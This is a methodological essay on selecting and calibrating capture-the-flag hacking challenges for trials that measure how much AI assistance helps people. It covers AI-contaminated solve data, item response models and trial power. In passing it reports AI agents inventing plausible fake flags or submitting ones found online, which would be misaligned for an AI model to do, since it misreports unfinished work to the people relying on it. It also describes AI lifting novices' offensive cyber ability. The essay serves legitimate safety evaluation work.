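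Before the trial, a designer can usually identify the necessary technique from players' write-ups and ask recruits whether they have seen it before. Identifying the technique is becoming harder for new challenges because, as Schneider and colleagues report, players publish fewer write-ups or share them only in closed groups. Players posted 11 write-ups on CTFtime for ENOFLAG's 2019 competition and one for its 2025 competition. Where no write-up exists, the designer can give the challenge to a few testers and tell half of them the name of the technique. If those testers finish quickly and the others get stuck, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge.

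## Checking recent solve data for AI assistance

The corrections so far assume that people produced the recorded solves. In recent competitions, AI systems did a growing share of the work, and public records rarely show which solves involved AI. A designer who predicts the control arm's results from the solve rates of AI-assisted teams will expect too many solves and may end up with a floor effect.

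### How AI changes each statistic

A single AI-assisted team can set a challenge's first-solve time. At AI vs. Humans in 2025, an AI agent called CAI solved the ThreeKeys challenge first, four minutes ahead of a human team, according to its developers (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025, *Cybersecurity AI*). That event labelled its AI entrants, so a designer can use the human team's time instead. But CAI also entered ordinary competitions. It joined Pointer Overflow, a 64-day event with 635 teams, on day 51 and solved 44 challenges in eight and a half hours. Those solves appear on the scoreboard alongside everyone else's, with elapsed times of about seven weeks, measured from the start of the event.

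Solve counts shift more gradually, depending on how many teams use AI. Suppose that people without AI solve a challenge at rate $h$, that a share $q$ of teams use AI, and that those teams solve it $r$ times as often. The recorded solve rate is then

$$h\,(1 - q + qr).$$

The best available figures for $r$ come from NeuroGrid, a three-day Hack The Box event in November 2025 in which 120 AI teams and 958 human teams attempted the same 36 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams, and 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent. These are the platform's own figures, from a briefing for the corporate security managers it sells training to.

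The 3.2 figure is an average of 36 ratios, so a challenge solved by 6 per cent of AI teams and 1 per cent of human teams counts as much as one solved by 60 and 10 per cent. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27 per cent for AI teams and 16 per cent for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that tried but solved nothing, most of which were human, raises the ratio to about 2.7.

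None of these ratios cleanly estimates what AI adds, because teams chose which side to enter. An "AI team" could also be almost fully automated. In *Neurogrid CTF*, the entrant 0ca (2025) describes starting the event by splitting all 36 challenges among six machines running a free model, which solved eight of them.

The advantage also varied by category, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, which can change how challenges rank by difficulty. Suppose half the teams at a later event use AI, and a forensics challenge and a secure-coding challenge both have a solve rate of 20 per cent. With those two values of $r$, the formula gives a solve rate for people without AI of 15 per cent on the first and 6.5 per cent on the second. Tang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they ran AI agents on the 17 new challenges from their university event. The best agent would have placed second,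 but some challenges that were hard for people were easy for agents, and vice versa, so no single correction factor can recover the ranking for people without AI.

### Falling times on Hack The Box

The longest record of first-solve times comes from Hack The Box's "machines", which are whole computers that players break into, first as an ordinary user and then as the administrator, or "root". Krell (2026), in *The Death of the CTF*, collected the times for 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025 from one player's public write-ups. The time to the first root access fell by about 16 per cent a year. Krell, who works for a security company, also compared the median times before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022:

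| Difficulty label | Before (machines) | After (machines) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 min (81) | 29 min (43) | −47% |
| Medium | 106 min (96) | 73 min (47) | −32% |
| Hard | 261 min (66) | 191 min (32) | −27% |
| Insane | 927 min (43) | 303 min (15) | −67% |

All four drops are statistically significant, but they don't show that the decline sped up when language models arrived. The midpoints of the two periods are about 4.3 years apart, and a steady fall at the rate Krell found would cut times by about 54 per cent over those years. Times in three of the four groups fell by less than that. Krell describes the trend as visibly steeper after 2022, but the reported tests compare times between the two periods, not how fast times fell within each.

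More players could explain part of the fall. Krell doubts it, arguing that extra players would speed up every difficulty level equally, whereas the Insane machines sped up most. But growth alone would produce a larger drop on Insane machines if solve times vary more there. Ten times as many teams would cut the median first-solve time by a factor of 2.1 if the standard deviation of log solve times is 1, and by a factor of 3 if it is 1.5. The drop in the table is also a factor of 3, but nobody has published how many people raced for each machine.

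Better tools and more write-ups are also plausible causes of the faster solves. Times fell by 61 per cent on medium Windows machines and by 12 per cent on medium Linux machines, and Krell suggests that attacks on Windows networks are more repetitive and better documented. That would help a language model, but also a person with a good script. The cause matters to a trial designer because control participants can usually have the newer tools but not the AI. Krell acknowledges that you can't tell from first-solve times which methods the winners used.

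Hack The Box's competition for corporate teams shows a similar fall and is even harder to interpret. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* gives the median time of all recorded solves as 1,564 minutes in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. These times are measured from the start of the event, and the challenges and competitors changed every year. An event with more easy challenges would have a lower median even if nobody had become faster. Four-fifths of the fall came between 2024 and 2025, before the strongest agents were available. The company calls the figures directional and says they can't isolate a cause.

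Its count of AI accounts is more useful. In 2026, accounts registered as agents submitted 4.2 per cent of flags but belonged to 17 of the top 25 teams. First solves mostly come from teams near the top, so AI probably affected first-solve times far more than 4.2 per cent suggests. That figure also excludes anyone who got the answer from a chatbot and submitted it from an ordinary account.

### The sudden change at picoCTF

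The strongest evidence of AI use in competition data is an abrupt change in a single year. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of records from picoCTF, which their institute at Carnegie Mellon University runs. The median first-solve time for hard challenges was between 40 and 340 minutes in each of the first five years, then fell to 5 minutes in 2026. The average solve rate on these challenges rose from between 5 and 7 per cent to above 18 per cent, and each of the top 50 teams solved every challenge.

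Kearns and colleagues considered three other explanations: easier challenges, leaked flags and a more talented field. They report that leaks normally produce a late cluster of solves among lower-ranked teams, whereas the fast solves in 2026 began as soon as the competition opened. Their case against easier challenges is weaker, because it relies on the organisers' judgement that difficulty had stayed the same. They also had no record of what players ran on their own computers. AI is still by far the most likely main cause, because five minutes is barely enough for a person to download and read the files, and gradual growth in players or tools wouldn't produce such an abrupt change.

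The security firm Include Security describes the same shift in *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account of the BSidesSF competition. In 2025, only one team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved them all, and every challenge had at least 25 solves. The top ten teams had fully automated their solving. The writer, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that they would have finished about 75th in 2026 without AI.

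### Dates and rules

The quickest check is the date of the event. Solve data from before November 2022 reflects almost no language model use. After that, AI assistance spread from easier challenges to harder ones. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player whose team regularly placed in the top ten at major events, reports that GPT-4 could solve many medium challenges from a single prompt but few hard ones. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Solve data from 2023 or 2024 is therefore probably still usable for hard challenges but doubtful for medium ones. For 2026, a designer should assume that an open online event includes AI-assisted solves at every level unless good evidence shows otherwise.

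On platforms that stay open all year, the date of each solve matters more than the date of the challenge. People may still be solving a 2019 challenge with AI assistance, so the designer needs either the solve count from the end of the original event or the individual solve dates.

The next step is to read the event's rules on AI, which vary widely between events. Hack The Box's rules for one 2026 event allowed AI as a "co-pilot" for writing scripts but excluded autonomous solving. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans every form of generative AI, including code autocompletion, but says the organisers won't enforce it.

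Players may not follow a competition's ban on AI assistance. RITSEC CTF 2026 prohibited autonomous solving and enforced the rule strictly. Its challenge lead, sylvie (2026), reports in *ritsec 2026* that the organisers disqualified over 100 of about 800 teams, including all but 8 of the 36 entrants ranked in CTFtime's top 50. The organisers mainly checked the top of the scoreboard, so more teams probably broke the rule. A designer using such an event should check whether the published solve counts and first-solve times still include the disqualified teams.

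In-person finals are easier to supervise. LakeCTF held one in 2026 under its full ban on AI, but EPFL, the Swiss university behind it, lists only ten finalist teams. Their solve times are less likely to reflect AI help than those from an open event, but they are even less like a novice's.

### Separate divisions

Some organisers now keep separate scoreboards for teams with and without AI. This is the most convenient arrangement for a trial designer because both groups attempt the same challenges under the same time limit, but the labels need checking. UMassCTF (2026) ran an "Old Fashioned" division that banned autonomous agents but encouraged players to use chatbots for questions, scripts and debugging, and it relied on an honour system. Its solve rates therefore describe people with an AI assistant, who in many trials would be the treatment group rather than the control group.

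Teams in that division could also submit the same flags on the regular scoreboard to earn CTFtime points, so adding the two counts would include some teams twice. Archives may not separate the divisions. For example, pwn.college's *UMassCTF 2026* lists 152 solves for a forensics challenge with no indication of which scoreboard they came from.

### Comparing years and inspecting the log

If an event has run for several years, the designer can compare challenges with the same organiser, category and difficulty label across years. The comparison needs several challenges per year because ordinary variation is large. At picoCTF, the yearly median for hard challenges varied more than eightfold before 2026, so a halving from one year to the next would have been weak evidence of AI assistance. A drop to an eighth of the previous low is much stronger evidence, especially when solve rates rise at the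 same time.

Solve times within a single event can also reveal AI use. Warning signs include many teams solving a hard challenge within minutes of its release, or one team submitting flags from several unrelated categories almost at once. However, a large team working in parallel can produce the second pattern without AI, and flag sharing can produce clusters of solves later in the event.

RITSEC's organisers used a more precise version of this test. sylvie wrote several challenges that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time, then checked how soon after submitting the event's welcome flag each team solved them. Many teams took less than ten minutes on one of them. The organisers didn't disqualify anyone for speed alone, but asked fast teams to explain their solutions. Players who had solved the challenges themselves explained their work enthusiastically,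 while most of the suspected teams sent polished, machine-written documents.

Wrong submissions turned out to be better evidence of AI use than speed. When a model can't solve a challenge, it often makes up a plausible flag based on the challenge's theme, and some players submit it without checking. Most of RITSEC's disqualifications came from such guesses. Kearns and colleagues describe a related sign at picoCTF, where some agents submitted fake flags they had found on websites. These signs are another reason to ask the organisers for their submission log.

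A designer who identifies suspicious teams can remove them and recalculate the first-solve time, the solve count and the denominator of the solve rate. If the ranking of challenges barely changes, AI use is a minor problem for ranking them. Removing teams only because they were fast is risky, since this also discards the best human players and makes every challenge look harder.

### Older or newer challenges

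Older solve records avoid most of this problem, but solutions to those tasks have been public for years. An AI assistant may have been trained on them or may find them by searching, which would make its help look more valuable than it would be on a new task. The old solve rate will also underestimate how often control participants succeed if they can search for the same write-ups. Blocking internet access in both arms prevents searching but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

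Old solve times can also overstate how difficult a task is for today's control participants, who have better tools than players had in 2019. If better tools account for half of the yearly decline that Krell measured, on a log scale, seven years of such improvements would nearly halve the time needed to solve a machine.

Newer challenges are less likely to be in a model's training data, but their solutions are soon published. Snyk's *Fetch the Flag CTF 2026* (2026) provided official solutions to more than 20 challenges eleven days after the event launched, and an assistant with web search could then find them. The advantage of using a recent challenge may therefore last only a couple of weeks unless researchers block web search. Recent challenges also have less reliable solve records.

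Solve data from events held before November 2022 are usually the best basis for estimating how the control arm will do, followed by data from hard challenges from 2023 or 2024. A 2026 challenge is worth using if the organisers can supply results from a supervised division without AI. It is also worth using if testing the assistant on unfamiliar problems matters enough for the designer to ignore the public solve data and directly measure how long people take to solve the challenge.

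## Putting challenges from different competitions on one scale

Once a designer has set aside the doubtful solve records, the remaining challenges usually come from several competitions, and their statistics aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues caution that a first-solve time depends on who entered the competition and on how researchers calculated it. Solve rates also depend on who entered. Comparing challenges across events requires the events to share something, such as a few challenges or teams.

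### Ranking within each event

The simplest method is to rank the challenges within each event and convert the ranks to percentiles. The middle challenge then scores 50 whether the event had 20 challenges or 60. This works acceptably if the events had similar entrants and a similar mix of challenges.

Solve rates and rankings within a competition measure difficulty only relative to the teams that tried the challenges, so they can't by themselves put a student event and an elite one on the same scale. Suppose that half the student teams solve challenge X, half the elite teams solve challenge Y, and each challenge ranks in the middle of its own competition. If the two groups swapped challenges, 95 per cent of the elite teams might solve X, while 5 per cent of the student teams might solve Y.

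The same ambiguity can arise within one competition. Kearns and colleagues report that the teams ranked sixth to fiftieth at picoCTF solved 71 per cent of the hard challenges in 2021 and 92 per cent in 2022. Either the hard challenges became easier or the teams became stronger, and the percentages alone don't show which.

### Why times go on a logarithmic scale

Suppose student teams take three times as long as elite teams on every challenge. The gap is 20 minutes on a challenge that takes the elite teams 10 minutes, and 8 hours on one that takes them 4 hours. Subtracting a fixed number of minutes can't correct both gaps, but the natural logarithms of the times differ by about 1.1 in each case, so subtracting 1.1 from every student log time puts the two events on the same scale.

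Logarithms also suit the spread of solve times. In the Austrian survey by Schachner and Wachter, the standard deviation of the CorpoFeed times was almost equal to their mean. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 16 per cent of solve times below zero hours, whereas one fitted to the logarithms can't produce negative times.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses log times throughout. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human attempts' times, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. For attempts of 1 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

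However, equal steps in log time aren't always equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR-style data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without requiring a straight-line relationship between difficulty and log human time. Difficulty for AI rose roughly in line with log human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller improvement for an AI system than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

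### The one-parameter model

An item response model gives each team an ability and each challenge a difficulty, and estimates both from the record of who solved what. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Nguyen and Zhang, in *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory*, describe as one of the field's most fundamental. It has one parameter per challenge:

$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}.$$

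Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a solve |
|---|---|
| −3 | 5% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

Suppose the student teams all have an ability of −1 and the elite teams all have an ability of 2. Challenge X then has a difficulty of −1 and challenge Y has a difficulty of 2, because each field solves its own challenge half the time. The 3-unit gap produces the 95 and 5 per cent in the example above. This gap is hard to establish because each event's results would look the same if both fields had an ability of zero.

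### Adding discrimination

In the one-parameter model, every group of solvers finds the challenges equally hard in relation to each other, so the order never changes. The two-parameter model relaxes this by giving each challenge a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply the chance of a solve rises with ability:

$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}.$$

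Take a challenge P with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, and a challenge Q with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 0.5:

| Team's ability | Solves P | Solves Q |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 44% |
| 1 | 88% | 56% |

Suppose strong teams find challenge P easier than challenge Q, while weak teams find Q easier. Q might depend on an odd piece of knowledge that skilled teams are only slightly more likely to have. A designer who recruits novices should compare the predicted solve rates at the novices' ability, because sorting by the difficulty parameter would put P and Q in the wrong order for them.

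The extra parameter needs more data. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tried models with one to four parameters on school mathematics competitions and AI test results, and found that one-parameter versions worked best. Some of those versions allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which is rarely necessary for a CTF because a flag is hard to guess. Too few solvers can also make the estimates unreliable. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, reports that difficulties estimated from 11 related AI models agreed poorly with both the models' overall error rates and human ratings. For a challenge with 18 solves, I would trust the one-parameter estimate of its difficulty more than any estimate of its discrimination.

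### What goes into the table

To fit either model, the designer needs a table with a row for each team and a column for each challenge. Each cell holds a 1 for a solve, a 0 for a failed attempt, or a blank if the team never tried. Unlike solve counts, this table shows which teams solved each challenge. For example, 20 solves by the top 20 teams suggest a harder challenge than 20 solves spread across the whole field.

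Plain averages are misleading when strong and weak entrants face different tasks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates security products tested against attacks of varying difficulty. A weak product (ability −0.5) faces only easy attacks, while a strong one (ability 2) faces mostly hard ones. By the one-parameter formula, the weak product would stop 73 per cent of port scans (difficulty −1.5), and the strong one would stop 50 per cent of the most sophisticated attacks (difficulty 2), so the weak product would look better on raw percentages. Similarly, a CTF challenge that only strong teams open can look easier than it is. An item response model corrects for this by accounting for those teams' other results.

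Scoreboards rarely distinguish a failed attempt from an untried challenge, and the choice between recording a 0 (failed) and a blank (untried) has a large effect on estimated difficulty. Suppose 1,000 teams all have an ability of 0, 300 of them open a challenge, and 150 solve it. If the 700 teams that didn't open it get blanks, the estimated difficulty is 0. If they get zeros, the solve rate drops from 50 to 15 per cent and the estimated difficulty rises to 1.7.

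Leaving unopened challenges blank is the better choice if, among teams of equal ability, those that skipped a challenge would have been as likely to solve it as those that opened it. That isn't true when cryptographers choose the cryptography challenges, because their results on other challenges understate their skill at cryptography. Fitting each category separately reduces the problem but leaves fewer challenges on each scale. Factor models, covered in a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, give each team several abilities instead of one.

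Gaps distort difficulty estimates much less when they are random. Liu and colleagues had results for 51 per cent of the cells in their table of AI models and tasks. When they deleted 70 per cent of those results at random and refitted their statistical model, the new difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the old ones. But teams don't skip challenges at random, so a CTF table with as many blanks could give much worse estimates.

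Challenges that nobody solved have no finite difficulty estimate in the basic model, because raising the estimate always improves the fit. Software that adds prior assumptions will still produce a finite estimate, but the designer should take it to mean only that the challenge was harder than the others in the data, and should not rely on the exact value.

### Aligning two events with anchor challenges

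Each event's scale has an arbitrary zero, which software often sets at the average team's ability. Anchor challenges, which appeared in both events, show how far apart the zeros are:

| Anchor | Difficulty in event A | Difficulty in event B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The challenges were the same in both events, so they looked easier in event B because its teams were stronger. Adding 0.5 to every difficulty from event B puts it on event A's scale. For example, the difficulty of a challenge that appeared only in event B rises from 0.9 to 1.4. The average team in event B has an ability of 0.5 on the shared scale and would solve the middle anchor 38 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the average team in event A.

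Real differences won't match this neatly. Suppose someone published a solution to the third anchor before event B, and its difficulty there fell to 0.3. The differences are then 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Using their mean, 0.83, would make every challenge from event B look too hard, but their median is still 0.5. With only one anchor, the designer couldn't notice the problem.

The designer also needs to check the spacing between the anchors. The anchors above are 0.8 units apart in both events, so a shift is enough. If they were 0.8 apart in the first event and 1.6 in the second, the designer would also have to halve the second event's scale before shifting it.

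Suitable anchors are scarce because organisers have little reason to reuse a challenge when solutions appear soon after most events. Parallel divisions of one competition sometimes provide them. A designer can also create anchors by giving the same group of testers a few challenges from each event.

### Aligning through shared teams

Teams that entered both events can also link the two scales. Suppose 40 teams took part in both, with an average ability of 0.8 on event A's scale and 0.3 on event B's. If their ability didn't change between the events, the shift is again 0.5. If event B took place a year later and the teams had improved by 0.4, their average ability on event A's scale was 1.2 by then, and the correct shift is 0.9. A designer who still used 0.5 would place every challenge from event B 0.4 units too low.

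Records from picoCTF suggest that returning players' ability changes. Kearns and colleagues found that 84 per cent of 800 accounts that competed in both 2021 and 2022 improved their percentile. About half would have improved if their standing relative to the field had been stable. Some of that gain may reflect new beginners, since the 2022 event had an expanded beginner track. Only 41 per cent of the 3,824 accounts whose second competition came after 2023 improved their percentile, but those players' ability may still have changed, because the whole field was improving quickly.

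A competitor's ability can also shift between events because conditions change. Claude Code solved 19 of 20 challenges at AI vs. Humans and 5 of 62 at Cyber Apocalypse 2025. In the one-parameter model, those results would make the typical Cyber Apocalypse challenge 5.4 units harder than the typical AI vs. Humans one. Much of that gap probably comes from Petrov and Volkov's setup, which wasn't designed for remote machines. Human teams' ability also shifts, though less, when members leave or when one event falls during exams.

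Rating systems allow ability to change over time. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) explains that on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, a problem has a rating of $d$ if a contestant rated $d$ has an even chance of solving it during the contest. By the usual formula for such ratings, if seven of ten contestants rated 2,000 solve a problem, its rating is about 1,850. Ding and colleagues used item response models for school competitions, where they thought it reasonable to assume that ability was stable, and a rating system called Glicko-2 for Codeforces and online chess puzzles. Glicko-2 treats each attempt as a match between the player and the problem, and becomes less certain of a player's rating after a long absence. A CTF version would need years of results on individual challenges from the same players. CTFtime's rankings can't replace these results because they rate teams on whole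 events.

### Using solve times and failures together

The models so far use only whether a team solved a challenge. A survival model also uses when, and it makes proper use of censored attempts, where the clock stopped before a solve. One simple version is

$$\log(\text{time}) = \text{difficulty} - \text{ability} + \text{random variation},$$

where the difficulty is now the log of the median time for a team with an ability of zero.

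The likelihood combines the probability density of each solve at its recorded time with the probability that each censored attempt would have taken longer than the time observed. The software then finds the parameter values that make the observed data most likely.

For example, five people of similar ability try a challenge in a three-hour session. Three solve it, after 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and two are still working at the end. The data give three different estimates of the typical time:

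| Treatment of the two unfinished attempts | Estimated typical time |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 min |
| Count them as solves at 180 min | 93 min |
| Treat them as longer than 180 min | 124 min |

The last row, which comes from a survival model with lognormal times, is the most believable because the third-fastest of the five people took 120 minutes. Using only successful attempts, as METR does for its human times, would halve the estimate here. The underestimate is larger on hard tasks because more attempts fail.

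Anchors work the same way in this model, but the shift now translates directly into a difference in speed. If the difficulties in event B are 0.5 lower on the log scale, its average team is about 1.65 times as fast.

If the designer knows that a team never opened a challenge, that result has no effect on the estimates, because the team spent zero minutes on it and the probability of needing more than zero minutes is 1. If the scoreboard shows only that the team didn't solve the challenge, the designer has to guess how long the team tried.

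The method also requires that people stop for reasons unrelated to their progress. Stopping because the session ended meets this condition, but giving up doesn't, because people who are stuck are more likely to quit. The simple version also assumes that everyone would eventually solve the challenge, which is wrong for a novice who has never seen the necessary technique. A more complex version allows for a share of people who would never finish, but the five attempts above can't show whether the last two people were slow or permanently stuck.

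### Human times from AI results

Liu and colleagues aligned benchmarks using AI systems that had attempted more than one of them, just as shared teams can link competitions. They fitted the two-parameter model to the results of many AI systems on METR's tasks, Cybench and three other benchmarks. To convert difficulty into minutes, they fitted a straight line between difficulty and the log of human time on METR's 170 tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a 10-minute one should take a person about 51 minutes.

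On METR's tasks, difficulty accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in log human time (an R-squared of 0.81). On the Cybench challenges that at least one model had solved, the R-squared was only 0.45, although 92.3 per cent of the predicted times were between half and twice the first-solve time.

The 92.3 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. With at most 40 challenges, it must mean 12 of 13, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, this figure and the R-squared together imply that the included first-solve times were fairly close to each other, with a log standard deviation of about 0.53. Predicting the median time for every challenge would then put about 81 per cent of them within the same band. Alternatively, the times may vary more widely and one or two predictions may have been very far off. In either case, the R-squared is better evidence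 of how well the method separates easy challenges from hard ones, and 0.45 is moderate.

There is also little data linking the two benchmarks. Of the nine models with Cybench results, only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o also has results on METR's tasks. The other links are indirect, through models that have results on a third benchmark, SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. The method therefore relies again on the stable-ability assumption, in this case that the models' relative skill is about the same in hacking as in programming.

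### What the agreement means

The calibration times come from individuals, yet the predictions are close to the fastest teams' times. This could happen even if the fastest-team bias is large. Suppose a challenge takes a skilled individual 4 hours and the fastest team 24 minutes, but training on similar challenges has made it as easy for AI models as a 24-minute programming task. The predicted human time would then match the first-solve time. It would also match if the individual needed only 24 minutes and the models had no special advantage. The agreement therefore shows that the fastest-team bias and the models' advantage are about the same size, but not whether they are large or small.

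Liu and colleagues' comparison with direct estimates is similarly ambiguous. They asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long an expert would take to solve each challenge, based on its description. The two models put the challenges in roughly the right order but consistently gave times longer than the first solves. Liu and colleagues count this as an error, but accurate estimates of an ordinary expert's time would also be longer than the first solves.

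A constant error of this kind doesn't affect the ranking. The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found is a bigger problem, because a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task can be about equally hard for AI. Many of Cybench's easier challenges have first-solve times in that range, so AI results may barely differ between them.

### Difficulty for models and difficulty for people

Ranking challenges by AI results would be convenient because models can attempt every challenge on a list overnight, leaving no missing results. But the evidence that the same tasks are hard for models and people is mixed, and most of it comes from exam questions.

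*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared question difficulty estimates from more than 20 language models with students' results and found an average rank correlation of 0.28. On 667 medical licensing questions, each tried by over 300 medical students, the correlation was 0.13. Li and colleagues also used a one-parameter statistical model to calculate difficulties from which questions the language models answered correctly, and these matched the students' results even less well. The language models agreed with each other more than with the students, so adding more of them wouldn't necessarily help. In the *RIDE* study, difficulties from 35 models had a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings of mathematics problems.

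Ding and colleagues, using thousands of models, found better agreement between models and people on primary-school mathematics. They showed people pairs of problems and asked which was harder, and the majority usually chose the one that was harder for the models. Agreement was weaker for science and common-sense questions, where many participants said they couldn't easily rank the pairs. The study also recorded people's judgements of difficulty, not whether they could solve the problems. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) similarly concludes from other studies that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but that how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

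Some hacking tasks also differ in difficulty for people and AI. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. In Zhang and colleagues' Cybench results, o1-preview earned 75 per cent of the partial credit on a cryptography challenge with a difficulty level of 3, but only 33 per cent on a forensics challenge with a level of 0. The first involved reconstructing a private key from leaked digits, and the second involved finding a flag in an email file.

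The relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI also changes as models improve. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes harder CTF challenges that participants found very difficult to solve in eight hours, even with August 2025 models available as chatbots. Newer AI agents let users without expertise solve all of them. In under a year, the challenges became far easier for AI, though presumably no easier for an unaided person.

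In an uplift experiment, a challenge's difficulty for models is therefore most useful for predicting the AI arm's results. It can also help predict the control arm's results if the designer first checks it against human results on some challenges from the same category. To rank challenges by difficulty, the designer needs models that fail some of them.

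## Choosing and piloting the challenges for a trial

A shared scale ranks candidate challenges by difficulty, but a trial can still fail if the whole set is too hard for its participants, as has happened in several published trials. Preventing this requires testing the challenges on people like those the trial will recruit.

### Trials that hit the floor

The AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the RAND trial, which Aguirre and colleagues ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks formed three attack chains, each with a series of questions that led participants through a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The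 estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

RAND's published summaries of the trial and its follow-up don't explain how the team set the difficulty of the chains, so there is no basis for blaming competition data for the floor effect.

The source of the difficulty rating is clearer in an older study from Meta. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested 31 security experts and 31 technical employees without security expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking one machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking another with both a search engine and the language model Llama 3 405B. Both were "easy" Hack The Box machines, which players had mostly rated in the lowest three of ten difficulty categories. No novice took full control of either machine, with or without the model.

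The time limit probably explains much of this. Novices had an hour to solve challenges that, in Krell's records, typically took the fastest player on the platform between half an hour and an hour.

Wan and colleagues could still compare the novices' partial progress because they had divided each attack into four phases, from scanning the network to gaining administrator access. The novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases without the model and 39 with it. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34), and practice may have contributed, since the session with the model always came second. The phase counts are still more informative than the counts of completed attacks, which were zero in both sessions.

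The same thing happens outside hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work, in which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed the full workflow. Results on the intermediate steps were again more informative, and suggested a modest benefit from AI.

Several of the practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason. A designer can do this with a CTF challenge by defining two or three checkpoints, such as finding the flaw and getting a first working exploit. Checkpoints are a useful backup, but they can't fully replace a suitable challenge, because help with the first steps of an attack may not lead to more completed attacks. In the RAND trial, uplift for novices was strongest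 on the first questions of each chain.

### The cost in participants

The cost of a floor can be expressed as the number of extra participants needed. Suppose AI access multiplies the odds of solving a challenge (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2.25. In the one-parameter item response model, this is equivalent to adding 0.81 to everyone's ability. If $p_0$ is the success rate in the control arm, $p_1$ the rate in the AI arm and $\bar{p}$ their average, the number of people needed per arm is approximately

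$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent significance test, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, at which the trial would detect the effect in four out of five repetitions.

| Success in control arm | Success in AI arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | 850 |
| 5% | 11% | 360 |
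| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 36% | 120 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 60% | 77% | 110 |
| 80% | 90% | 200 |
| 95% | 98% | 750 |

The AI is equally helpful in every row by this measure, but a trial with a baseline of 2 per cent needs almost nine times as many people as one with a baseline of 40 per cent. The number required hardly changes between 20 and 60 per cent, so any baseline in that range is good enough.

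Even 97 people per arm is more than many trials have. If half of RAND's 157 participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them. An 18-point gap between groups of that size, such as 40 versus 58 per cent, would have a standard error of 11 points and a p-value of about 0.1. So the trial's easiest chain may have been about the right difficulty, but with too few participants attempting it to give a clear result.

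Giving each person several challenges reduces the number of people needed, but the reduction is limited because someone who solves one challenge is more likely to solve the next. If each person attempts $m$ challenges and the correlation between any two of their results is $\rho$, the required number of people is multiplied by $(1 + (m-1)\rho)/m$. With four challenges and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement falls from 97 people to about 46. This reduction requires all four challenges to be of suitable difficulty. If two of them are so hard that almost nobody solves them, they take up half of everyone's time and add almost no information.

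### Making the shortlist

Competition statistics are most useful for choosing which challenges to pilot. The shortlist should cover a wide range of difficulty because the gap between competitors and participants is uncertain. An ordinary team may take between 2 and 25 times as long as the first team to solve a challenge. If the trial's participants were as fast as an ordinary team, the challenge that half of them solve in two hours could have a first-solve time between about 5 minutes and an hour. With slower participants, the range would start even lower. A designer who shortlisted only challenges with first-solve times near 30 minutes might find that all of them were too hard.

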